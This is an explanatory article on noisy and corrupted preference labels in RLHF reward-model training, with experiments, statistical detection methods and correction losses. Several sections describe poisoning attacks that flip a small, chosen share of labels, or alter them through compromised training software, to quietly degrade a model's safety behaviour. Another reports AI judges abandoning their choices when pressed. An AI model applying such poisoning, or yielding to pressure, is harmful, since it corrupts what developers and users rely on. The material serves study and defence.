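Few developers would investigate a loss of 0.9 points, and errors in the test labels hide some of the damage. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong and a model goes from right to wrong on 100 pairs, 75 would count as new errors and 25 as new successes, so the measured loss would be only 50. Wu puts the noise already in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, but it may be higher. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the dataset's labels only 63% of the time, which would mean about 25% of the labels are wrong if researchers and labellers made independent mistakes equally often. *RLTHF* (2025) also reversed the 25% of labels that a reward model trained on the full dataset disagreed with, and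 found that this improved language models trained on the data. Some of that 25% is probably honest disagreement.

The formula for flips predicts that flipping 25% of labels halves the gap between two nearly equal answers. Larger gaps halve sooner, at about 19% flips if honest labellers prefer one answer 90% of the time. The smaller model's 16.3% would fit pairs on which 94% of honest labellers agree, but that much agreement seems unlikely in a dataset as disputed as this one. The larger model's 32.6% doesn't fit the formula for any pair, because flipping more than 25% of labels should shrink every gap by more than half. Both models saw each pair only once in training, so they may not have reached the scores that fit the labels best. The 32.6% is also less certain than it looks, because Wu read it off a fitted curve and tested no rate between 30% and 50%.

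A small drop in accuracy can hide many changed decisions. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smaller model ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the clean model. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so the model must have gone from right to wrong on about 6.1% of pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. Two models trained on identical labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips did not cause all of these changes.

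Random flips favour neither long nor short answers, yet the scores followed length more closely as flips increased. As the labels become less informative, any existing tendency to score long answers highly has more influence. At 50% flips, the ordinary correlation between score and length dropped to 0.15 because the scores had almost stopped varying. But a correlation based only on the order of the scores reached 0.39, so the model was still partly sorting answers by length. Labels with half their values flipped at random contain no information, so this ordering probably came from the model's starting state.

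Smaller margins can sometimes help. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) measured how far reward models' predicted probabilities were from the actual results. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels cut the average error in those probabilities from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model trained on clean labels had been overconfident and the flips happened to correct for that.

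### Picking the best of 64 answers

To test whether smaller margins affect what users see, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The reward models picked the highest-scoring answer from sets of increasing size, from one answer to all 64. A clean reward model then scored the chosen answers.

With clean labels, picking the best of 64 answers raised the clean model's score by 0.335. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the selected answer to a random one about 58% of the time. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels, and at 50% flips it was almost zero. But the corrupted models' own scores for the selected answers kept rising as the sets of answers grew.

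Those rising scores are unavoidable. If the scores were random numbers from a bell curve, the highest of two would average 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 64 would average 2.3 above. A developer who looks only at the reward model's scores will see improvement even if the labels are worthless.

The clean model is a weak measure of quality because it was trained on the same noisy dataset and shares any bias in it, including the preference for length. The experiment therefore measures how far the corrupted models departed from the clean one, and nobody checked which answers people preferred. Wu also tested only selection. Full reinforcement learning could do more damage because the language model can adapt to whatever the reward model scores highly.

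### People who defended a choice they had not made

Wu's experiment with people tested whether labellers would notice a wrong label. Fifty workers on Prolific, all fluent in English, each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After half of their choices, Wu showed them the chosen answer on a new page and asked them to explain why it was better. On four of those ten pages, Wu secretly showed the rejected answer instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Psychologists used the same trick in 2005 with photographs of faces, and people noticed 13% of the swaps.

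The Prolific workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unreported, and 39 of the 50 workers never objected. One of them had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the rejected answer, which said Lucifer was a planet, and the worker praised it as specific and accurate.

The 91% probably overstates how often people lost track of their choice. Of the 200 explanations, 69 described the answer the worker had originally chosen, so those workers remembered it at least partly. Another 42 described the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to classify, such as "Good response. I like it". The page had no question about whether it showed the right answer, and some people may have noticed the swap without saying so. Nine workers who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

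The experiment also doesn't show that 91% of labels are unreliable. The workers made their choices before Wu swapped anything, and a normal project would have recorded them correctly. Wu did not ask anyone to judge the same pair twice, which would have directly measured how stable their preferences were. The closest evidence is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

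A labeller's choice that could easily have gone the other way is still an honest answer, so it isn't contamination. It may also be harmless, because when two answers are equally good, unstable choices split evenly and correctly give both the same score. Unstable choices do harm when people have a real preference but tiredness or the page layout determines which button they press. Those labels weaken the signal as random clicking does, or bias it if the same thing influences everyone.

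The experiment does show that a written explanation is poor evidence that a label is correct. A labeller may even defend a label that a software fault has reversed. Wu describes such a fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of AI ratings. Correcting this scoring bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Someone found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, but only months after the dataset's release.

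AI judges had a different weakness. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between answers, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected the false claim, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some models apparently caught it by rereading their own explanations, since DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when Wu had the models choose without giving a reason. Most models also switched when Wu stated their choice correctly but urged them to reconsider, at a median rate of 91.4%. Developers have no reason to argue with an AI judge during labelling, so this weakness matters more when a person reviews the judge's decisions in conversation with it.

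### Flips that depend on the answers

Real labellers probably make more mistakes on some pairs than others. Wu tested the effect of this by flipping 30% of the labels in two ways. Flipping the labels on the pairs with the smallest difference in score almost eliminated the margin, while flipping those with the largest difference left it largely intact. The smaller model's ordering changed on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

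Wu attributes this to close pairs teaching a reward model the most, which is true of correct labels but not of flipped ones. Once a model has learned a reward gap of 3 between two responses, another correct label widens the gap with a gradient of only 0.05, compared with 0.5 for either label on a tied pair. A flipped label narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.95, so flips on clear pairs should do more damage than flips on close ones.

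Other experiments also fail to support Wu's result. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, chose which labels to flip by the difference between the two answers' scores, presumably starting with the largest. Flipping 5% of the labels this way cut accuracy on ordinary chat from about 89% to between 54% and 58%. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, compared uniform flips with two kinds of noise that fall mostly on close pairs, and found that all three did about the same harm. Part of the difference from Wu's result may be that many close pairs in their experiment kept correct labels, whereas Wu reversed the labels on all of the closest pairs. Wu tested only one flip rate, so the finding needs repeating.

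Some labellers also grade how much better an answer is. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on labels with seven grades, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted the labels by either moving them one grade up or down, or replacing them with a random grade. The table gives the model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

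| Labels corrupted | Moved one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Even when every label was off by one grade, the model did as well as with clean labels. These shifts never reversed a preference, since a +1 could become only 0 or +2, and neither favours the other answer. Afsharrad and colleagues call the shifts systematic, but each was equally likely to go up or down, so the result doesn't show how the model would do if labellers all favoured the same kind of answer.

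A random grade favours the wrong answer three times in seven. Replacing half the labels with random grades therefore reverses about 21% of the clear preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Given the equivalence between random clicking and flips, this should do roughly as much damage as flipping 25% of the labels. It lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. The smaller differences in the table may be due to chance. For example, accuracy on reasoning questions was higher with three-quarters of the labels replaced (72.4%) than with half replaced (61.9%).

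Label flips that favour one kind of answer do more damage than random flips. In *Learning Where It Matters*, Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model directly on HH-RLHF labels. They flipped some labels at random in one test, and in another they flipped labels by length so that the data favoured shorter answers. The table shows how often the model trained with ordinary direct preference optimization favoured the right answer.

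| Labels flipped | Random flips | Length-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by one point, while flipping the same number based on answer length left the model barely better than guessing. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose labellers originally chose the shorter answer in half the pairs, and every flip favours the shorter answer. With 10% flipped, the labels favour the shorter answer in 60% of the training pairs, so a model could match them almost as well by looking at length as by judging the answers. With 20% flipped, that share rises to 70%, and length predicts the labels better than anything the model had learned from the clean data.

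A method designed to cope with noisy labels did better when 10% of labels were flipped, scoring 62.1%, but at 40% its score fell to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing. Protection against random errors can therefore fail badly when the errors share a direction. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also tested flips that depend on features such as length, and found that accuracy fell sharply as the number of flips grew.

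The length-dependent column doesn't fall steadily (10% flips look worse than 20%), so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between the columns is large enough to take seriously.

### Why the studies disagree about robustness

Shen and colleagues conclude that reward models are extremely robust to noise, because accuracy was largely unaffected until they had flipped 30–40% of labels. They trained four models on four datasets, and with 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of the accuracy they had with clean labels.

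Those percentages make the results look better than they are, because a model that guesses is still right half the time. The 78.9% is for Llama2-7B trained on HH-RLHF. If its clean accuracy was around 67%, like that of Wu's smaller model, the flips lowered it to about 53% and removed nearly everything the model had learned. At the same flip rate, Wu's smaller model kept about 93% of its accuracy but lost more than half its margin.

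Model size doesn't reliably predict robustness either. Wu's larger model was more robust than the smaller one, and Wu suggests that bigger models may tolerate more corruption. But in Shen and colleagues' results on HH-RLHF, a 350-million-parameter model kept 88.6% of its accuracy, more than Llama2-7B. A chat version of Llama2-7B, which is the same size, kept 92.7%. Its makers had already trained it with human feedback, including part of HH-RLHF, so it probably needed the new labels less. These experiments give no reliable way to extrapolate to commercial reward models, which often have 7 to 70 billion parameters or more.

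The experiments also start with different amounts of noise. If a quarter of the HH-RLHF labels are already wrong, flipping 10% of labels at random brings the total to 30%, because some flips correct existing errors, and flipping 30% brings it to 40%. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by having an 11-billion-parameter reward model label every pair and treating its choices as correct.

Their study was an early test of how noise affects the finished language model. They trained a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and reply in conversations, then measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version, using an 11-billion-parameter model as judge. Below 30% noise, each extra 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. This fits the arithmetic, in which the number of labels needed rises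 steeply as the share of flipped labels approaches 50%. A large dataset can have more labels than it needs when noise is low, then quite suddenly have too few as noise increases. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50% it made the model slightly worse.

Some studies also count honest disagreement as noise. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from their noiseless versions, and the researchers' predicted relationship still held, though a little less closely. They had generated the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, in which disagreement is most likely on close pairs, so most of the differing labels were on those pairs. Contamination at the same rate would probably do more damage.

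Results vary even when the task has a correct answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, replacing some correct solutions with the model's own most common wrong one. Most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well with up to 30% wrong solutions as with none. The Qwen model tolerated 70% on mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. Models that learned the clean problems fastest were generally less robust, perhaps because they were memorising the solutions. No single percentage is therefore a safe limit for bad labels, and a developer would have to repeat the experiment with its own model, data and the kind of errors its labellers make.

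### Labels altered to change one behaviour

Most random flips have little effect, because they are spread across every topic and often fall on pairs that matter little. An attacker who chooses which labels to flip can do much more damage with fewer flips. An overview in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) contrasts attacks that add new data, which may need many examples, with attacks that flip a small, carefully chosen share of existing labels.

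Shi and colleagues tested this with about 102,000 safety-related pairs. They flipped up to 5% of the labels, choosing the pairs that contributed most to what the reward model learned about safety. The table shows the accuracy of their 3-billion-parameter model.

| Labels | Safety questions | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.9% | 89.1% |
| 5% flipped at random | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| 5% flipped selectively | 75.1% | 90.5% |

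The selective flips lowered safety accuracy by almost 20 points but did not hurt performance on ordinary chat. A developer who looked only at the chat results would have been more worried about the random flips. Flipping even 0.5% of the labels, or about 500 pairs, reduced safety accuracy to 86.9%.

In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh (2025) studied what happens when a developer's training software secretly alters the preference labels. A quarter of their 6,192 pairs involved hate speech, and they flipped labels only in those pairs. Flipping all of those labels lowered one reward model's overall accuracy from 65.7% to 59.1% and the other's from 66.7% to 63.4%. The corrupted reward models generally gave higher scores to texts on the targeted subject, and language models trained with them behaved differently from those trained with clean reward models.

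Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of change. If a model's accuracy on hate-speech pairs fell from 66% to 34%, and those pairs made up a quarter of the test, its overall accuracy would fall by just eight points. When Entezami and Naseh flipped a quarter of the hate-speech labels, about 6% of the dataset, the two models lost 2.1 and 1.0 points. Even then, the behaviour of the trained language models changed noticeably. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the experiments used a clean reward model rather than people to score the results.

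*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Junlin Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports the smallest effective share of corrupted labels among these experiments. The attacks were meant to make a reward model rank outcomes picked by the attacker above or below others. In a test of language-model safety, altering 0.3% of the labels succeeded almost every time. Many of the other tests, on robot control, video games and product recommendations, required altering between 1% and 10%. Existing defences against corrupted data did not reliably stop the attacks. Checking labels by hand would not reliably expose them either, because a false preference can look like an unusual but sincere one.

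A single labeller in a large project could alter 0.3% of the labels, but labellers see only their assigned pairs and can't search the whole dataset for the most influential ones. The contractor who sometimes chose the worst answers was therefore much less dangerous than these experiments might suggest. Someone at the supplier or the developer with access to the finished dataset would be a more serious threat.

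Shi and colleagues could see the damage because they measured safety separately from chat. A developer can detect damage this way on any topic it thinks to test, provided the attacker hasn't also altered the test labels.

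## Estimating which labels are bad when no answer is correct

A developer with real labels has no list of the bad ones and no answer key to check them against. A vote for B over A may be a flipped label, the sincere view of a minority, or a nearly random choice by someone who found the two answers equally good.

### Why one label per pair isn't enough

In Cai and Li's example, a 60:40 split could come from careful labellers who disagree or from random clicking on answers that everyone ranks the same way. Labelling more pairs once each would measure the split more precisely but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

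Statisticians call a problem like this unidentifiable. Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, give an example with three possible answers, which labellers chose 25%, 45% and 30% of the time. Two sets of error rates fit these data equally well, but one implies that the second answer is correct 59% of the time and the other implies 70%. They show that identifying the errors takes at least 2C − 1 labels per item, where C is the number of possible answers, so a choice between A and B needs at least three labels.

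If every pair has a better answer, the developer needs to estimate three unknowns, which are how often the better answer is A, how often labellers get it wrong when it is A, and how often they do when it is B. One label per pair provides only one number, the share of votes for A. Two labels per pair provide two numbers, the shares of 2–0 and 1–1 splits, since 0–2 splits make up the rest. Three labels per pair provide three numbers, as many as there are unknowns.

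Even with three labels, the counts would look the same if labellers were usually wrong and the answer that seemed better in each pair were really the worse one, so the developer has to assume that people do better than chance. The calculation also works only if one answer in each pair is better. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), some labels express a stable preference, some a weak one and some none, and the field has no tools yet to tell them apart.

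### What agreement between labellers reveals

On a clear pair, where all honest people prefer the same answer, two labellers agree if both labels are right or both are flips. If the flips are independent and happen at a rate ε:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Two labellers agree on a clear pair 82% of the time at 10% flips and 68% of the time at 20%. A developer could work backwards from the agreement rate to the flip rate, but only for pairs already known to be clear. If nobody flips and 80% of people honestly prefer A, two labellers will agree 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, of the time, the same rate as for a clear pair with 20% flips.

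Following the same people across many pairs helps more. If a few labellers produce most of the flips, they will keep dissenting, even on pairs where everyone else agrees. Researchers can also show someone the same pair again a week later. A person with a sincere minority view should repeat it, while someone who clicks at random will match their earlier choice only half the time. Repetition won't catch people who always choose the longer answer, though, because they will choose it both times.

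### The Dawid–Skene method

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method for using such records in 1979. It estimates the better answers and the labellers' reliability together:

1. Guess the better answer in each pair by majority vote.
2. Count how often each labeller matches these guesses, and use that as their reliability.
3. Recalculate the chance that each answer is the better one, giving more weight to reliable labellers.
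4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl all label the same 100 pairs. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Carl 60%, but the developer doesn't know this. If their mistakes are independent, they should all agree on about 44 pairs, while the other two outvote Ana on 12, Ben on 14 and Carl on 30. Step 2 therefore gives them reliabilities of 88%, 86% and 70%.

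When Ana chose A and the other two chose B, either she is right and they are both wrong (probability 0.88 × 0.14 × 0.30, or 0.037), or she is wrong and they are both right (0.12 × 0.86 × 0.70, or 0.072). Her chance of being right is therefore 0.037 out of 0.109, or 34%. Majority vote had counted her as wrong on all 12 such pairs. With partial credit for these and similar cases, the reliabilities become 86%, 84% and 63%.

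After many rounds, the estimates settle at the true values of 90%, 80% and 60%. The estimated chance that Ana is right when outvoted has by then risen to 60%, so the method uses her answer instead of the other two's. This raises the share of correct answers from about 88% under majority vote to 90%. The full method also keeps a separate error rate for each kind of answer, so it can detect, for example, that someone calls too many pairs a tie.

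The gains can be larger. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested the method on simulated votes about product categories, with three, five or seven votes per item. The method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote, or 3.0 to 3.5 points when none of the simulated labellers was adversarial. But each product had a correct category, so the researchers could check the results.

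*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to real preference labels from MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 labellers. It allowed three outcomes: A is better, B is better or a tie. The average reliability was 0.646, compared with about 0.33 for guessing. Scores below 0.4 mostly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a low score can result from too little data.

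The method classed 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% when every vote counted equally. Huang and colleagues dropped the ties and gave less weight to pairs that reliable labellers disagreed about. Language models trained on the resulting data usually did a few points better on standard tests, where an AI judge compared their answers with those of a reference model. For example, one model's win rate on a set of difficult prompts rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

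This suggests that the cleaned labels are more useful for training, but it doesn't show that the labellers with low scores were careless. The method assumes that each comparison has one true outcome, so a careful person with unusual tastes looks unreliable. If the aim is to represent what different people want, giving that person's labels less weight makes the dataset worse.

Most developers also can't apply the method to public datasets, because many don't identify the labellers. HelpSteer2, the second dataset Huang and colleagues used, had no labeller names, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as one person.

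### Using the model as another labeller

Repeated labels are expensive, since three labels per pair cost three times as much as one. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, get by with one by using the language model under training as a second opinion. If the model gives the recorded choice a probability p, and the labeller's reliability is r, the chance that the label is correct is:

pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r))

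For a labeller with 80% reliability and a choice to which the model assigns a 30% probability, this comes to 63%. Training then counts the label as 63% of a vote for the recorded choice and 37% of a vote for the other answer. A labeller's reliability is the average of the first percentage over all their labels, and the calculation repeats as the model learns.

Cao and colleagues prove that this method recovers each labeller's true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. No real model meets that condition, but the method worked well in a test where they treated GPT-4o's choices as the true preferences and added known amounts of noise. On MultiPref, it raised one model's length-adjusted win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

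This approach risks being circular. If the starting model is biased towards flattery, it will rate labellers who dislike flattery as unreliable and those who share its bias as reliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to incorrect labels.

### When the labellers share a chatbot

The Dawid–Skene method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carl start pasting every pair into the same chatbot, which gives them the same reply and picks the answer people prefer 70% of the time. They now agree on every pair and always form the majority, so the method estimates their reliability at 100%. Ana is still right 90% of the time, but she matches the chatbot on only 66% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3), so her estimated reliability falls to 66%. Further rounds don't change these estimates, because the method now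 treats the chatbot's choices as the correct answers.

Agreement among labellers can fail to expose a language model even when most of the group is honest. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) tested whether a model could replace a person in a group of labellers without noticeably changing how much the group agreed. The model could do this for film ratings, but not for fact-checks of political claims.

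Yichi Zhang's team designed a method for this problem based on peer prediction, which scores people by how well their answers predict those of others, without needing to know the right answer. An older version gives a labeller credit for agreeing with a colleague on the same question, then subtracts how often the labeller's answer to one question matches the colleague's answer to a different one. This removes agreement that comes from habit, as when both always say "yes".

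Zhang and colleagues add a step in which the buyer's own chatbot labels the pairs. The buyer then groups the pairs by the chatbot's choice and compares labellers only within each group. Suppose people prefer A in 70% of the pairs where the chatbot chose A, and honest labellers make independent mistakes 10% of the time. The table shows how often three kinds of labeller would agree with an honest colleague on those pairs.

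| Labeller | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 82% | 55% | 27 points |
| Copies the chatbot | 66% | 66% | 0 |
| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The copier agrees with the honest colleague more than half the time, but only because both tend to choose A. Once the buyer knows what the chatbot chose, the copier's answer adds no information about the pair being labelled. The honest labeller scores well by agreeing with colleagues in ways that the chatbot's choice doesn't explain.

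This works only if the buyer's chatbot resembles the one that the cheats use. Zhang and colleagues had five language models label the same questions three times each. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels were more closely related to people's labels than two experts' labels were to each other, so judging by agreement alone would have made a GPT-4 user look better than an expert. Accounting for a separate set of GPT-4 labels reversed this. When the two sets came from different models, a lot of unexplained agreement often remained.

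The method also assumes that cheats either answer honestly or don't try, although they can switch between the two. Its guarantee doesn't cover someone who works out an honest answer and then distorts it. Zhang and colleagues say that catching those people may require many questions with verified answers.

To test the method, they replaced some of the MultiPref labellers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original labeller scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat (guessing would give 50%). The last column gives the value that each method fell below in a tenth of the trials.

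| Method | Average | Worst tenth of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid–Skene | 68% | 41% |
| Older peer prediction | 70% | 43% |
| Peer prediction with a chatbot's labels | 85% | 77% |

Dawid–Skene did well when few labellers copied GPT-4 but got much worse as more of them did. It was often the better choice when the only bad labellers were careless people. The new method usually beat the older peer prediction even if the buyer had the chatbot label only half the questions.

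Even 85% is too low to justify dismissing people. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off that catches 80% of the cheats also flags about 27% of the honest labellers. Among 100 people, including five cheats, it would flag four cheats and 25 honest people. The scores are more useful for deciding whose work to check first, which could save a lot of effort if AI use is as concentrated among labellers as it is among survey workers.

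The simulated cheats copied GPT-4 on every question, and the buyer's labels came from GPT-4 too. A cheat who used a different chatbot for one pair in five would be much harder to detect.

### Tracing a reward model's errors back to labels

The methods so far look for suspicious people. Influence functions look for individual labels that make the reward model worse. They estimate how the model's errors on a small trusted set of pairs would change if a particular label counted slightly more in training:

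influence = −(gradient of the trusted loss) × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the label's loss)

A gradient lists how much a loss would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. The Hessian, H, measures how sharply the training loss curves, and so how far one label would move the model. A label with positive influence pushes the model towards more errors on the trusted pairs.

Calculating H⁻¹ exactly is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, approximate it and compress each label's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients for 100,000 labels takes about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then takes about a minute and a half.

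They tested this on 15,000 labels from HH-RLHF. In one version they flipped 6.6% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another they flipped 4.2% to favour flattering ones. A flipped label had a higher influence score than an unflipped one 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Other methods based on scoring each label reached about 60%.

The results depended heavily on the trusted set. To find labels that favoured length, the team used pairs where the better answer was also short. As few as 50 trusted pairs were enough, but pairs from a different dataset lowered the 80% to 62%. A developer therefore has to suspect a particular bias before looking for it, and find people it trusts to judge that question.

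Min and colleagues also looked for bad labels in the original dataset, without added flips. People reviewed the 100 labels that did the most harm on the short-answer set and judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 ties. In a random 100, they judged 13 wrong, 69 right and 18 ties. Reviewing the most harmful labels first therefore finds more than three times as many bad labels for the same number of reviews, though more than a third of the flagged labels were right.

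### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the fraction ε of labels that are flipped, but not which ones, can correct for them during training. Let L be the loss for the true label and R the loss for the reversed label. Ordinary training on the flipped data minimises (1 − ε)L + εR on average, but the developer wants to minimise L alone.

The solution is to give each recorded label a weight a and its reverse a weight b, chosen so that R cancels out. A recorded label is correct with probability 1 − ε, so the average loss is:

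(1 − ε)(aL + bR) + ε(aR + bL) = [(1 − ε)a + εb]L + [(1 − ε)b + εa]R

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. Solving for a and b gives the corrected loss that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues use:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(label) − ε × loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2ε)

When 10% of labels are flipped, the weights are 1.125 and −0.125. If the reward model scores the better answer 1 point higher, L is 0.31 and R is 1.31. The corrected loss is then 0.19 for a correct label and 1.44 for a flipped one. The average is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1.44 = 0.31, which equals L.

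At 40% flips, the weights grow to 3 and −2, so chance differences between labels have a much larger effect. The correction has another weakness when each pair has only one label. Because the weight on the reversed label is negative, the model can always lower its loss by widening the gap in favour of the response labelled as better, even if the label is a flip. A large model that memorises its training data can do this.

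The R terms cancel only if the developer uses the right flip rate. Suppose 80% of honest labellers prefer A and 10% of labels are flipped, so A gets 74% of the votes. A developer who assumes 30% are flipped would calculate that (0.74 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 110%, of honest labellers prefer A. No score gap can produce a share above 100%, so training would keep widening the gap without reaching a best value.

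The correction also requires the flip rate to be the same everywhere. Suppose the honest share is 80% on two topics, but 10% of labels are flips on one and 30% on the other. If the developer corrects both with the true average of 20%, the estimated honest shares would be 90% and 70%. The fitted gaps would be 2.20 and 0.85, when both should be 1.39. Without correction they would have been 1.05 and 0.49, so the correction leaves the topics slightly further out of proportion. And if the flips favour shorter answers, as in Cho, Kim and Kim's experiment, no single rate describes them.

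### Results at 20% and 40% flips

Wang and colleagues compared the corrected loss with a newer one of their own. The newer loss assumes that the recorded label has a probability of (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P), where P is the reward model's probability for that choice. This is mathematically the same as the approach in the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which assumed that people sometimes answer at random. The newer loss reduces the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model. If the model scores the rejected answer 3 points higher than the chosen one, the label's influence falls from 0.95 in ordinary training to 0.12 with an assumed flip rate (ε) of 20%.

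They trained reward models on HH-RLHF and on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, and used each model to pick the best of 20 answers. The table shows how often GPT-5 preferred the chosen answer to the language model's default one.

| Data and model | Flips added | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss | Wang's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3B | 20% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 78.9% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama 3B | 40% | 69.7% | 72.4% | 72.6% |
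| HH-RLHF, Qwen 1.7B | 20% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 61.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen 1.7B | 40% | 43.9% | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| TL;DR, Llama 3B | 20% | 76.4% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| TL;DR, Llama 3B | 40% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 77.5% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.7B | 20% | 76.2% | 73.6% | 80.0% |
| TL;DR, Qwen 1.7B | 40% | 63.3% | 64.7% | 71.6% |

The corrected loss helped the Qwen model on HH-RLHF but made little consistent difference elsewhere. It did much better when Wang's team skipped the reward model and trained the language models directly on the labels. When they flipped 40% of the HH-RLHF labels, the corrected loss raised the Llama model's win rate from 69.8% to 84.4%, close to the 85.6% their own method achieved. Cao and colleagues, however, found that direct training with the corrected loss did worse than ordinary training on one of their two models and about the same on the other. They hadn't flipped any labels, so there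 may have been fewer wrong labels to correct for.

Wang's team proves that their loss still finds the best solution if the developer assumes too many flips. But the proof treats the true preference in every pair as certain. Suppose 80% of people honestly prefer A and no labels are flipped, but the developer assumes 30% are. The loss then pushes the gap between the two answers as wide as it would for a unanimous preference. This preserves the order of the answers but loses the information about how many people disagreed.

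Another approach is to leave suspicious labels out. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares each label with those of similar answers and ignores the ones that fit worst. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, with some labels deliberately flipped, the method cut the average squared error from 0.083 to 0.063. The developer still has to choose what share of labels to keep, and the best share was roughly one minus the noise rate. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when bad labels follow a consistent pattern, as labels from a shared chatbot would.

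### How noisy are public datasets?

These corrections need a noise rate, and researchers usually try several and keep the one that works best. Pan and colleagues estimated the rate for five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model gives a low probability.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
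| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

Nobody checked whether the flagged labels were wrong. A low estimate of bad labels may only mean that the labels are predictable. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI model, whose mistakes are probably consistent enough for another model to learn them and not flag them.

Pan and colleagues' counting method may partly explain the high figure for HH-RLHF. They list 321,600 samples, exactly twice the number of training pairs, so they apparently assessed each answer on its own. A labeller's choice of the better of two poor answers could then look like a mistake.

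Other estimates for HH-RLHF are much lower, roughly 10% to 25%. Min and colleagues found 13 wrong labels in a random sample of 100, which is within that range. Wu's results are also a reason to doubt that 39% of the labels are random flips. If they were, even a perfect reward model could match only 61% of the test labels, but Wu's smaller model matched about 67%.

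## Which survey safeguards carry over to preference labelling

Statistical corrections are applied after a developer has bought the labels. Survey researchers also try to keep bad respondents out or catch them during the survey, and a developer could copy many of these checks cheaply.

How well a check carries over depends partly on how much work each person does. A labeller may give thousands of labels on one project, which is enough to measure that person's reliability, while a survey respondent often takes only one ten-minute survey. But a label is a single click, so there are no written answers like those that exposed many bad survey respondents.

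### Connections, devices and subject knowledge

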